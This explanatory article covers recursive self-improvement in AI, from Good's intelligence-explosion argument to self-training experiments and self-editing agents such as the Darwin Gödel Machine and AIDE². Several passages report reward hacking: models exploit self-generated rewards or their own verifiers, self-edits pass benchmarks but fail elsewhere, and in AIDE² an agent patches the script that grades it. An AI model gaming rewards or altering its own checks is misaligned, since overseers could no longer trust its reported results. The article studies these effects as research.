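# Recursive self-improvement of AI systems: returns to model size and compute, and the automation of AI research and development

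## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems and thereby becomes better at making the next improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a chain in which each AI system designs a better one. The idea is about sixty years old and was speculative for most of that time. Conitzer writes that it now seems plausible because current AI can program, do mathematics and research, use tools and work coherently over long periods. AI companies have started to pursue it.

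*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a loop spread across AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing hardware, in which the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. A company whose models help its staff build better models could fit that description. The word "self" can misleadingly suggest a single program editing its own code, though some systems do work that way. The term also has a looser use. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that work on software agents now applies it to loops that improve prompts, tools or memory while the model stays frozen.

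### Models, compute and agents

Most of the systems discussed here are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers build one in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason.

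Post-training turns this text predictor into a usable assistant. Developers usually train the model on examples of good answers first, then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a verifier scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The verifier is whatever judges an output right or wrong, such as a test, a person, another model or the model itself.

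Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For pretraining, engineers commonly use the approximation

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can raise the total by enlarging the model, adding text or running more reinforcement learning, so a model with more training compute behind it is not always a larger one. Research trials use computing power too. That share is experiment compute, and it competes with the share that serves users.

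An agent acts over many steps, unlike a model that answers one question and stops. It runs some code, reads the result, decides what to do next and continues until it meets a stopping condition. The instructions, tools, memory and control code that make this possible are its scaffold, which many papers call a harness. A scaffold is ordinary text and code, so an agent can read and edit its own in minutes, while changing the model's weights takes a training run.

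### The improvement loop

Work on improving an AI system follows a cycle. A researcher or an agent proposes a change, such as adding worked physics problems to the training data. Making the change requires writing code and perhaps training a model. The changed system is then tested, and the change is kept or discarded based on the score. The next round starts from the version that was kept. In its survey of such systems, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counts a process as a loop only if the modified system becomes the starting point of the next round.

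Human researchers ran this cycle long before AI could help with it, but AI systems can now take more of the steps. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, singles out A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the whole post-training loop of a model with 30 billion parameters (in effect, weights). Over four rounds and several weeks, it proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched the runs, read the evaluations and chose what to keep, all without human intervention. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the top human submission scored 0.87. Partway through, the system detected that its own development score was rising without any gain on the external target, and it changed its search in response. People had set the objective and the range of changes it could try.

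### Single, repeated and recursive gains

Suppose a coding agent solves 40 of 100 programming tasks. Its developer gives it ten hours to rewrite its own scaffold, and the new version solves 46, a single gain. The developer then gives each new version another ten hours, and the scores rise to 51, 55 and 58. The gains are now repeated, but the agent may not have become any better at rewriting scaffolds, because a fixed procedure that worked through a list of obvious fixes could produce the same scores.

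Self-improvement is recursive in the strong sense only if the improved agent is also better at making improvements. Given the same ten hours and the same starting point, it must achieve more than the old version would have. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "self-evolution", in which a fixed updater changes the agent, and recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which the updater also changes. That definition of RSI is slightly too broad, because an agent can rewrite its updater and make it worse.

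The scores alone can't show whether the agent is getting better at improving. In the example, the gains shrink from six tasks to three, but the agent may still be getting better at improving while the remaining tasks get harder. Growing gains would be just as ambiguous, because a fixed improver may have reached code that is easier to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. If each state of the system is only ever paired with the improver that came with it, no number of records from those pairings can separate the effect of the improver from the effect of the state.

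They propose a swap test as a remedy. An earlier and a later improver start from identical copies of the same system, with the same budget, and an independent test compares what they produce. In the example, the original agent and the 58-task agent would each get ten hours with a fresh copy of the original scaffold, and neither could paste in its own code. If the original again reached 46 and the later agent reached 53, the later agent would be the better improver, at least from that starting point. A claim of compounding would also require repeated swap tests in which the improver's advantage grows, with the full cost counted.

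### From proof to testing

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. His argument does not establish how much better each machine would be or how long the next would take to design. Good also expected that, until such a machine existed, people and machines working closely together might achieve the best intellectual results.

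Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described the feedback more precisely with the idea of a "seed AI", a system able to understand and improve its own design. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) called human culture weakly self-improving, because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire while the brains that acquire it stay roughly the same. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving, because its improvements would feed back into the intelligence that makes them.

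Yudkowsky did not expect self-improvement to help much at first. He expected programmers to dominate the early stages, with the AI taking over parts of their work before it could match their creativity. He called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". He also thought the comparison with culture did not justify a forecast of exponential growth, because culture grew under a powerful but constant intelligence, while a seed AI would begin with a weak intelligence that changes.

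Neither account explained how a machine should decide which changes to accept. *Gödel Machines*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), sets a strict rule for this in its design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the available information about its environment, and a utility function, which puts a number on expected future success. A proof searcher then looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes the option of searching for something better, so a successful proof also shows that waiting is not worthwhile.

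The drawback is that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove to be one. Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that every consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, and limits on time and memory prevent the machine from finding many other proofs. Language models face a more basic obstacle, because nobody has axioms from which to prove that a new training recipe will make a model better at programming.

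Modern systems therefore test. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, a coding agent that edits its own code, keeps the ancestor's name but replaces proof with benchmark scores. Testing makes the loop practical and also lets false improvements in. Chen, Zhu and Zheng work out what happens when a loop tries 99 changes that do nothing at all. Each score contains independent random error, and the loop keeps any change that beats the best score so far. The nth score has a 1/n chance of being the highest yet, so the expected number of accepted changes is

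1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

If the errors are normally distributed, the winning score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the starting score, even though the system has not improved. Errors in real loops are rarely independent, so these figures are a reference point rather than a prediction. They still show why a loop needs a final test on tasks that weren't used to choose the changes.

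### What current systems change, and who checks

Chen, Wang and Qu sort the literature first by what a system improves. Changes to a scaffold or to trained weights can persist after a task ends and support later rounds of improvement, while changes to an output are lost. Their survey counts work on outputs, work on scaffolds, and methods that adjust weights while a model is in use together.

| What changes | Example | Papers |
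|---|---|---|
| Outputs | A model criticises and revises its draft | 393, including scaffolds |
| Scaffold | An agent edits its instructions, tools or memory | Counted with outputs |
| Weights, in a training phase | A model trains on its own checked answers | 340 |
| Verifier | A model becomes a better judge of answers | 318 |
| Research process | Agents devise and run AI experiments | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. These counts partly reflect the search terms, and keyword rules sorted most of the papers, so the counts show only roughly which topics researchers publish on. They are weak evidence about unpublished work inside AI companies.

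The survey also classifies systems by how much people still do. A person may review every change, as a programmer does with AI-written code. With more automation, a test or model evaluates each change, while people audit the outcome and decide what to deploy. A closed loop has no human review. Most of the surveyed work falls in the middle category, and nearly all of it improves a system against a fixed, external standard, which Chen, Wang and Qu call bounded self-refinement. They reserve "open-ended" RSI for systems that also change the standard or the improvement process. This distinction is separate from the one between repeated and recursive gains, because an agent could become better at making improvements while still being scored on a fixed test.

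Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that bounded self-refinement works and is already used in industry, while open-ended RSI is still limited by compute, by its need for information from outside the loop, and by the tendency of closed loops to degrade. They also find that self-improvement tends to be more successful when the verifier is better. Proof checkers support the strongest results, followed by running code against tests, then learned judges, and last a model's confidence in its own answers. They present this as an observed pattern, not a measured law, but one experiment they cite fits it well. Models from three providers criticised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. When a single verification step was added in the third round, the revisions began to add new information again.

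Wu, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address recursive gains more directly in a September survey also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They find that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. Existing studies do not establish that self-improvement can be unrestricted or that it reliably accelerates.

Few studies run the experiment that would show whether a system has become better at making improvements. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies up to October 2026, of which 90 describe their own system as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 60% report a test on tasks that were not used to select changes, and 22% check the results of two or more complete reruns. An AI assistant did much of the work of classifying the studies, and in a random sample classified by people the shares were lower, at 45% and 14%. Twenty-six studies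 claim that their system became better at making improvements, but only four compare an earlier and a later version of the improver from the same starting points and with the same budget. The other claims may still be true, but without this comparison it is unclear whether the improver got better or simply had more time and easier material.

How far the loop can go depends on three broader claims. The first is that larger models and more training compute increase the relative gains from self-improvement, meaning that a larger model closes a bigger share of the gap between its present score and a perfect one. If so, scaling up would strengthen the loop as well as the model. The second is that AI may be able to do most of AI research and development (AI R&D), which includes all the work of developing new models, from choosing research questions to running training and judging results. Any slow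 part that people must still do would limit the overall pace. The third is that checking by AI may reduce human scrutiny over time. An error in the verifier could then pass from one generation of systems to the next with fewer people able to catch it.

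## Self-training experiments: whether larger models gain more

The claim that larger models gain relatively more from improving themselves comes mostly from experiments on self-training, in which a model trains on its own outputs after checking and filtering them. Self-training changes the model's weights but not its scaffold. Researchers can repeat the same procedure on models of several sizes, which makes the effect of size easier to isolate than in a company's whole development process.

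### One round, step by step

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a mathematics question without access to the solution. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random, and 40 of them are correct. The developer then prompts the same model to judge each answer, still without the solution, and it accepts 26 of the 40 correct answers and 24 of the 60 wrong ones. The developer trains the model on these 50 accepted answers, 52% of which are correct. If the training works well, the model will then get this question right about 52% of the time.

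Only the question comes from outside the model. In this example the model judges poorly, accepting two of every five wrong answers, but the round still helps because the model accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If it accepted both at the same rate, the filtered set would still be 40% correct and training on it would achieve nothing.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this gain a name and a formula. Let J(f) be the average score of the answers that a generator f writes, and J(f | g) the average after a verifier g has filtered them. The generation-verification gap is

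gap(f, g) = J(f | g) − J(f).

In self-training, f and g are the same model. The relative gap divides the gain on each question x by the room left for improvement on that question, and then averages over all questions:

relative gap(f, g) = average over x of [Jₓ(f | g) − Jₓ(f)] / [U − Jₓ(f)],

where U is the highest possible score, which is 1 if answers are simply right or wrong.

In the example, accuracy rises from 40% to 52%, a gap of 12 points. The relative gap divides this by the 60 points the model was short of a perfect score, which gives 20%. On an easier question, a rise from 80% to 86% is a gap of 6 points but a relative gap of 6/20, or 30%. For right-or-wrong questions, the relative gap is the proportional fall in the error rate. The case for using it is that a strong model's few remaining errors tend to be subtle, so filtering out even some of them takes good judgement.

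Both quantities describe the filtered answers before any retraining, and retraining can change other things too. When Song and colleagues retrained, two of their models gained more in the first round than the gap could explain, because training had also taught them to put the final answer in the format the scoring program required.

### The 2024 results by model size

Song and colleagues tested base models, which are pretrained but not post-trained, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and judged them, and the researchers compared several ways of judging. In multiple choice, an answer's score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In chain-of-thought judging, the model writes a short justification before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In a tournament,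 the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance.

The clearest trend appeared when the models gave scores from 1 to 10. On school mathematics problems, the relative gap rose with pretraining compute, roughly in a straight line against its logarithm, with a different slope for each family. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The figures for the Qwen-1.5 family, which has the most sizes, show the difference:

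| Weights | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

Song and colleagues call the rise monotonic, although the 7-billion model falls below the 4-billion one. Between 4 and 72 billion weights, the relative gap more than doubles, but the gap itself grows only from 2.1 to 2.5 points. Most of the increase comes from the denominator, because the largest model has about half as many errors left to remove. The result is still meaningful, because the largest model gains slightly more from a smaller and probably harder set of errors. The Llama-2 family better supports the claim that larger models gain more, since its gap grew from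 0.3 points at 7 billion weights to 3.4 points at 70 billion.

The smallest models gained almost nothing from this kind of judging, even when they answered a fair share of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues conclude that self-improvement requires a minimum of reasoning and instruction-following ability. The evidence for a minimum is less clear with other kinds of judging. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained only 0.6 points from written scores but up to 4.6 from multiple choice. Multiple choice was erratic at larger sizes too, and in one setting it made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model's answers worse by 5.6 points.

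The trend also weakens in post-trained models. Song and colleagues found it in the Llama-2 chat models, though they tested only three, and did not find it in the post-trained Qwen-1.5 or Qwen-2.5 models. They excluded post-trained models from the main experiments because post-training may already include some self-improvement. That was sensible for a controlled study, but the models that companies now use to help with research have all had extensive post-training.

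### Sudoku and trivia

Checking a finished Sudoku takes much less work than solving one, so the puzzle ought to suit self-training. Trivia ought not to, because a model that does not know a fact has little basis for judging an answer about it. Song and colleagues tried both, with 288 four-by-four Sudoku grids and 3,610 trivia questions. These are the results for the Qwen-2 family, with accuracy in percent and gaps in points:

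| Weights | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Sudoku relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.51 | −0.06 | 0.66 | −0.09 | −0.15% |
| 1.5 billion | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 | −0.61% |
| 7 billion | 29.09 | 0.79 | 2.09 | −0.07 | −0.01% |
| 72 billion | 41.45 | 0.28 | 8.82 | 16.99 | 20.81% |

On trivia, no model gained even one point. On Sudoku, filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.82% to 25.81% and did not help the other models. That 17-point gain is 193% of the baseline and 18.6% of the headroom, the 91.18 points between the baseline and a perfect score. The published relative gap also measures gain as a share of headroom, but it is slightly higher, at 20.81%, because it averages over puzzles instead of pooling them. "Relative improvement" could mean the gain as a share of either the baseline or the headroom, and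 the two measures can rank models in opposite orders because a low starting score inflates the first.

Size alone did not guarantee a gain. On the Sudoku puzzles, Llama-3.1 with 70 billion weights gained 5.5 points, while Llama-3, also with 70 billion, lost 0.8. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen plenty of checked mathematics during pretraining but little or no checked Sudoku, so only a model with enough general reasoning ability could work out how to check the puzzles. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

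### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect

A larger model is usually better at both judging answers and writing them. Song and colleagues separated the two effects by having one model (the verifier) judge the answers of another (the generator), within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gap grew with a larger verifier when the generator was fixed, and shrank with a larger generator when the verifier was fixed.

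A weak model's wrong answer may contain a visible slip, such as a total that does not follow from the line above. A strong model makes fewer such slips. Its errors are more likely to come from something like misreading a condition at the start and then doing the arithmetic correctly, which a verifier has to understand the problem to notice. The absolute gap probably stayed flat as models grew because they got better at judging answers while their remaining errors got harder to judge.

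This also limits self-improvement, because the gap between verifying and generating answers closes if training makes a model better at writing answers without making it equally better at judging them. A developer also cannot count on an older or cheaper model to do the checking, since Song and colleagues found that a smaller verifier did not always produce a positive gap with a larger generator.

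### Why the gains run out

Song and colleagues next ran several full rounds, with retraining, on Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion weights. On grade-school problems the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. The answers also became less varied. The researchers measured this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@k rose from round to round for small k, as it should if the model is improving, but fell for large k, which means the model could no longer solve some questions it used to solve occasionally.

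In a further test, variety did not fall when the filter used the true answers instead of the model's own judgement, but it still fell when a 72-billion-parameter model did the judging for a 7-billion-parameter one. The likely cause is that an imperfect verifier repeatedly accepts some wrong answers, and training then concentrates the model's output on them.

Newer models show the same diminishing gains. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, used logic puzzles about an island where each person either always tells the truth or always lies. A model with 4 billion weights from Google's Gemma 3 family judged its own solutions, and the researchers trained it to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. Over three rounds its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, then 43.3%, then 44.1%. Its pass@32, the share of puzzles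 it solved at least once in 32 attempts, rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%, so it had mostly become more consistent at solving puzzles that were already within its reach. When the second round used true labels instead of the model's own judgements, accuracy reached 53.2%, so the model could still learn much more than it did from judging itself.

Self-training can run for much longer if each round brings new problems. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues first trained a very small model on additions of up to 16 digits, with correct answers provided. In each later round, the model solved 50,000 additions one digit longer than before and trained on its own answers. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. The method depends on the model usually being able to solve problems slightly longer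 than those it trained on, such as 17-digit additions after training on up to 16 digits.

Harder tasks, such as multiplication, required filtering the model's answers before training on them. Without a filter, errors from each round spoiled the training data for the next, and after seven rounds the model solved only 13.7% of six-by-six-digit problems. The researchers then trained five copies of the model and kept an answer only if at least four agreed and it was not suspiciously short. With that filter, accuracy was nearly perfect up to nine-by-nine digits, though the researchers, rather than the model, decided how much harder to make the problems. The saturation that Song and colleagues found therefore comes from training repeatedly on the same questions, and a developer who can generate slightly harder ones may avoid it.

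### Later tests of the size claim

The addition experiments also gave some early support to the claim that larger models gain more. Lee and colleagues repeated them with Llama models of 1 and 3 billion weights and compared these with the original 14-million-weight model. The Llama models reached longer additions in fewer rounds, and the larger one did best. However, the Llama models had already been pretrained, while the original started from scratch, so their advantage over it may reflect prior knowledge as well as size. The comparison between the two Llama models mainly tests the effect of size, but it covers only one task.

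Qi and colleagues give a fuller comparison. They trained Gemma 3 models of three sizes on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight. In the simpler method, the model only judges its answers. In the other, it also writes feedback and revises them. The last column shows what the same kind of training achieves with true labels:

| Weights | Before | Self-judged | Self-judged with revision | True labels |
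|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

With simple judging, the 4-billion-weight model closed 14% of the distance to a perfect score and the 12-billion model only 7%, so the relative gain was largest at the middle size. With revision, however, the 12-billion model got 87% of the improvement that training with true labels would have given it, compared with 72% for the 4-billion model. The larger model had less to gain from this training data but depended less on outside answers. The researchers used a Gemma model with 27 billion weights only as a reference point and did not train it on its own answers.

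Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before self-training helps. That number is tentative because the study has no Gemma model between the 1-billion model, which started at 7.8%, and the 4-billion model, which started at 31.0%. A Qwen model in the same study started at 17.3% and gained about two points, which looks more like a gradual increase than a threshold. The 30% figure also can't be a general rule, because the 72-billion Qwen-2 model gained 17 points on Sudoku from a starting accuracy below 9%.

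In self-training, a model's ability to judge solutions may matter more than its ability to solve problems. In a sample of 50 correct solutions, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model accepted 26 and the 1-billion-parameter model accepted 16. A model that rejects most of its correct answers has few good examples left to learn from.

Reasoning models, which post-training has taught to work through a problem at length before answering, show a similar peak. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, gave Qwen3 models of three sizes the same unlabelled questions. Each model wrote eight solutions per question and put each one through three kinds of check, repeated five times, and a solution entered the training data only if it passed every time. One round of training gave these average gains in points, with the share of the remaining headroom in brackets:

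| Weights | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.2 (3%) | 4.4 (5%) | 2.1 (2%) |
| 4 billion | 8.4 (16%) | 5.6 (8%) | 4.2 (7%) |
| 8 billion | 4.6 (10%) | 2.7 (4%) | 5.0 (8%) |

The largest model gained most only in programming. Lee and Liang's explanation is that all three models trained on the same questions. The smallest may have been unable to write or recognise good solutions to many of them, while the largest could already solve many and had less to learn. If that is right, harder questions would shift the largest gains to larger models, and the experiments so far have measured how well the questions suited each model as much as the effect of size. Lee and Liang leave this to future work.

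In programming, where a computer can run the answers, the smallest models have sometimes gained most. *UCoder* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen2.5-Coder models invent programming problems, write about 100 tests for each, and produce many solutions. It then trained the models on solutions from the largest group that behaved identically, because correct programs tend to behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways. On a test of basic Python, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 72.0% to 85.2%, closing 47% of the gap to a perfect score, and the 32-billion model rose from 86.2% to 89.7%, closing 25%. On competition problems, the 7-billion model gained almost ten points, while the 14- and 32-billion models each lost about one. These figures come from each model's best round of training, which was the sixth for the smallest model and the fourth for the largest.

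*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) also reports the largest relative improvements for the smallest models, on puzzles solved by writing a program that transforms a coloured grid. The 7-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its score. This is weaker evidence against the claim that larger models gain more, because the improvements are measured relative to starting scores, and the larger models started higher.

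So the trend from 2024 has not held reliably for the gains from retraining. Very small language models usually gain little, and there is fair evidence that larger ones judge their own work better. But above a few billion weights, the share of headroom that a model closes rises with size in some experiments and falls in others. Almost all the models in these experiments had 72 billion weights or fewer, and most were far smaller, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable models of 2026.

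### Reinforcement learning on a model's own signals

The experiments so far mostly trained models in separate rounds, each on a fixed batch of filtered answers. Reinforcement learning instead updates the model continuously, and some researchers have tried it with rewards that come from the model itself. One common reward is majority vote, in which the model answers a question several times and each answer that matches the most common one earns a point.

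He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested five rewards of this type, based on agreement or confidence, mainly on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. At first, training on the majority vote worked as well as training on true answers. Then the reward kept rising as the model's answers agreed more often, but its accuracy in mathematics fell, which is reward hacking. The researchers tried a wide range of training settings, and nearly all of them eventually led to a decline. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 training steps.

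He and colleagues prove that such rewards make a model's most likely answers even more likely. If a model answers "12" in 60% of its attempts and "15" in 40%, rewarding the majority answer pushes the share of "12" towards 100%, whether or not 12 is correct. This helps on questions where the most common answer is right and hurts where it is wrong. When the researchers trained on 25 problems one at a time with a confidence reward, the answer that was most common at the start became more common on 22 of them.

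How long a model lasts before it collapses depends heavily on its earlier training. A Llama base model with 8 billion weights collapsed by step 40, while a Qwen base model with 1.5 billion lasted until about step 200. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The length of the run therefore seems to reflect how often a model's confidence is justified, and size is at best a rough guide to that.

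*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in programming for Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights. In a short pilot with a Gemma model with 4 billion weights, accuracy rose from 0% to 32.8% in about 15 steps and fell back to 0% by step 20. The pilot was a single run, and the paper explicitly does not claim that the pattern is universal.

Collapse is less of a danger when the model can actually check its answers. He and colleagues also used a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a correct expression is hard, but checking one takes only arithmetic. Models of 1.7 and 4 billion weights that judged their own expressions kept improving without collapsing. The rewards became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own verifier, but then recovered. An expression is no harder to check when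 a stronger model wrote it, unlike a long argument in words.

### From larger gains to runaway growth

Even if Song and colleagues' scaling result held exactly and larger models gained relatively more, it would not follow that self-improvement will run away, with each better model making a bigger jump than the last. Song and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, and they consider it unrealistic to expect indefinite improvement from a process that adds no new information.

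Suppose the relative gap really is a straight line in the logarithm of pretraining compute C:

relative gap = a + b × log₁₀ C.

Suppose b is five percentage points and a model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP has a relative gap of 10%. Reaching 15% then takes 10²⁵ FLOP, and reaching 20% takes 10²⁶. Each further five points takes ten times as much compute. The line must also flatten eventually, because a relative gap cannot exceed 100%.

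Self-training does not move a model along this line, because C counts only pretraining. A 7-billion-parameter model that has trained on its own filtered answers does not acquire the gap of a 72-billion-parameter model. In the experiments, its gap was smaller after training than before. For the process to sustain itself, the gains would have to help the developer obtain the next tenfold increase in compute or find algorithms that make it unnecessary. Self-training experiments do not measure either effect.

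A model that gains more per round does not necessarily keep improving for more rounds. In a hypothetical example, two models both start at 50%. The smaller one closes 10% of its remaining gap to 100% in the first round, 3% in the second and nothing after that, so it stops at about 56%. The larger one closes 20%, then 6%, then nothing, and stops at about 62%. The larger model gains about twice as much, but both stop improving after two rounds. This would fit the observation by Song and colleagues that models of all sizes saturate at a similar rate. Even if the larger model closed 20% of its remaining gap in every round, its gains would shrink from 10 points to 8, then 6.4.

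That last slowdown is partly due to the measure, since no model can score above 100% on a fixed test. Addition has no such ceiling because the numbers can always get longer, and Lee and colleagues found that progress on it sped up. Models that had completed more rounds could handle numbers further beyond the lengths in their training data, so the researchers could raise the difficulty by more each time. In multiplication, with a faster schedule of this kind, the model reached ten-by-ten-digit problems in 19 rounds instead of 41.

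Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a gain that speeds up the next one. It required an endless supply of problems with a known order of difficulty, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty is hard to define for most real tasks. They also used accuracy on the test set to decide how far to jump, so they relied on correct answers the model was supposed to do without. Without a swap test, the speed-up may reflect a better starting point in each round rather than a better improver.

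## Agents that rewrite AI software

An agent can also edit the software around a model without changing the model's weights. This software includes the agent's own scaffold, the code that trains a model, and the routines that run on the chips. Test results then determine which edits are kept. Engineers at AI companies do much the same work. This kind of loop also gives the agent more room to change itself, because it consists partly of code it could edit.

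### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Tokyo company Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) in 2025. It begins with a single coding agent, a language model with fixed weights and simple tools for running commands and editing files. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has.
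2. A separate diagnostic step reads the parent's code and past test results and writes an instruction about what to improve.
3. The parent follows the instruction by editing a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a few programming tasks, then a larger set if it does well enough. If it still works, it joins the archive.

The archive lets the DGM return to a weaker agent whose code turns out to be a better starting point, whereas a simpler loop would always continue from the best version so far. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the DGM, tested the effect of removing the archive. The full system learned to predict with 71% accuracy whether conferences had accepted a paper, but without the archive its median score stayed at zero.

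Over 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) raised its score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50%. In this benchmark, an agent receives a real bug report and must write a fix that passes the software project's own tests. The DGM's agents had acquired better editing tools, better handling of long inputs and a step for reviewing their own work.

The benchmark also guided the choice of parents, so selection probably inflated the final score. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the DGM gained 24 points on the tasks that guided its search but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark, which consists mostly of tasks the agents had not seen. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a wider discrepancy in a related system, the Mendel Gödel Machine. Its accuracy on 60 guiding tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the resulting scaffold gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks. An agent from a rival method lost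 3.4 points on one of them. Sakana AI also acknowledges the problem, and says that in two years of building such systems it has seen edits that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment.

### AIDE² and its held-out tests

The DGM's agents practised on programming tasks. Weco AI, which develops research agents, applied a similar loop to AI research tasks in a system called AIDE². *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE² as two nested loops.

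In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of a trained model. It tries one change after another, sees a public score for each, and submits one solution when a fixed dollar budget runs out. The system grades that solution on private data. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's code and its private grades, then rewrites the code. The new version replaces the old one if its average grade is higher. Every version gets the same budget, so a new version can't win by spending more. The research agent also can't tune its solutions to the private data, because it never sees them.

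AIDE² ran for eight days without human intervention and tried 99 rewrites. It kept seven, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, AIDE² kept two and four rewrites.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a loop that tried 99 useless changes would accept about four by chance, and seven or more in roughly one run out of nine. Better evidence comes from four outside benchmarks that were not used in selection: programming contests (10 tasks), machine-learning competitions (22), research codebases (18) and a physics-based weather model (one). The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four.

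Progress was uneven, however, and the version from step 47 did better than the final one on the machine-learning competitions and the weather model. The weather result is the most surprising, because the selection tasks included nothing like it. Both evolved versions found the same kind of improvement to the model's numerical methods in all three attempts, while the original and human-built agents each matched it at most once. With only one task of this kind, it is hard to know how far the skill extends.

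Most of the rewrites dealt with familiar engineering problems. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its attempts descended from one draft. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, from cautious to aggressive, and every fifth step it develops the best solution under a different strategy. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. This made its prompts about 7 times shorter on the machine-learning competitions and about 50 times shorter on the programming contests. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can pay for more attempts.

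Other changes are harder to assess. One new rule penalised solutions with suspiciously high scores, but it never changed the agent's choice when the researchers replayed it on the held-out runs. Another patch repaired a scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. The repair was legitimate, though it may account for part of the rise in the selection grade. It also shows that the agent could edit the code that graded it.

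Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting during the eight days. Each accepted version became the starting point for the next edit, but none of these versions did any of the editing, so the main run shows repeated gains from a fixed improver. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) would not count this as self-improvement, because one agent performs the tasks and a separate agent improves it. The DGM comes closer, since the agent that solves the programming tasks also makes the next edit.

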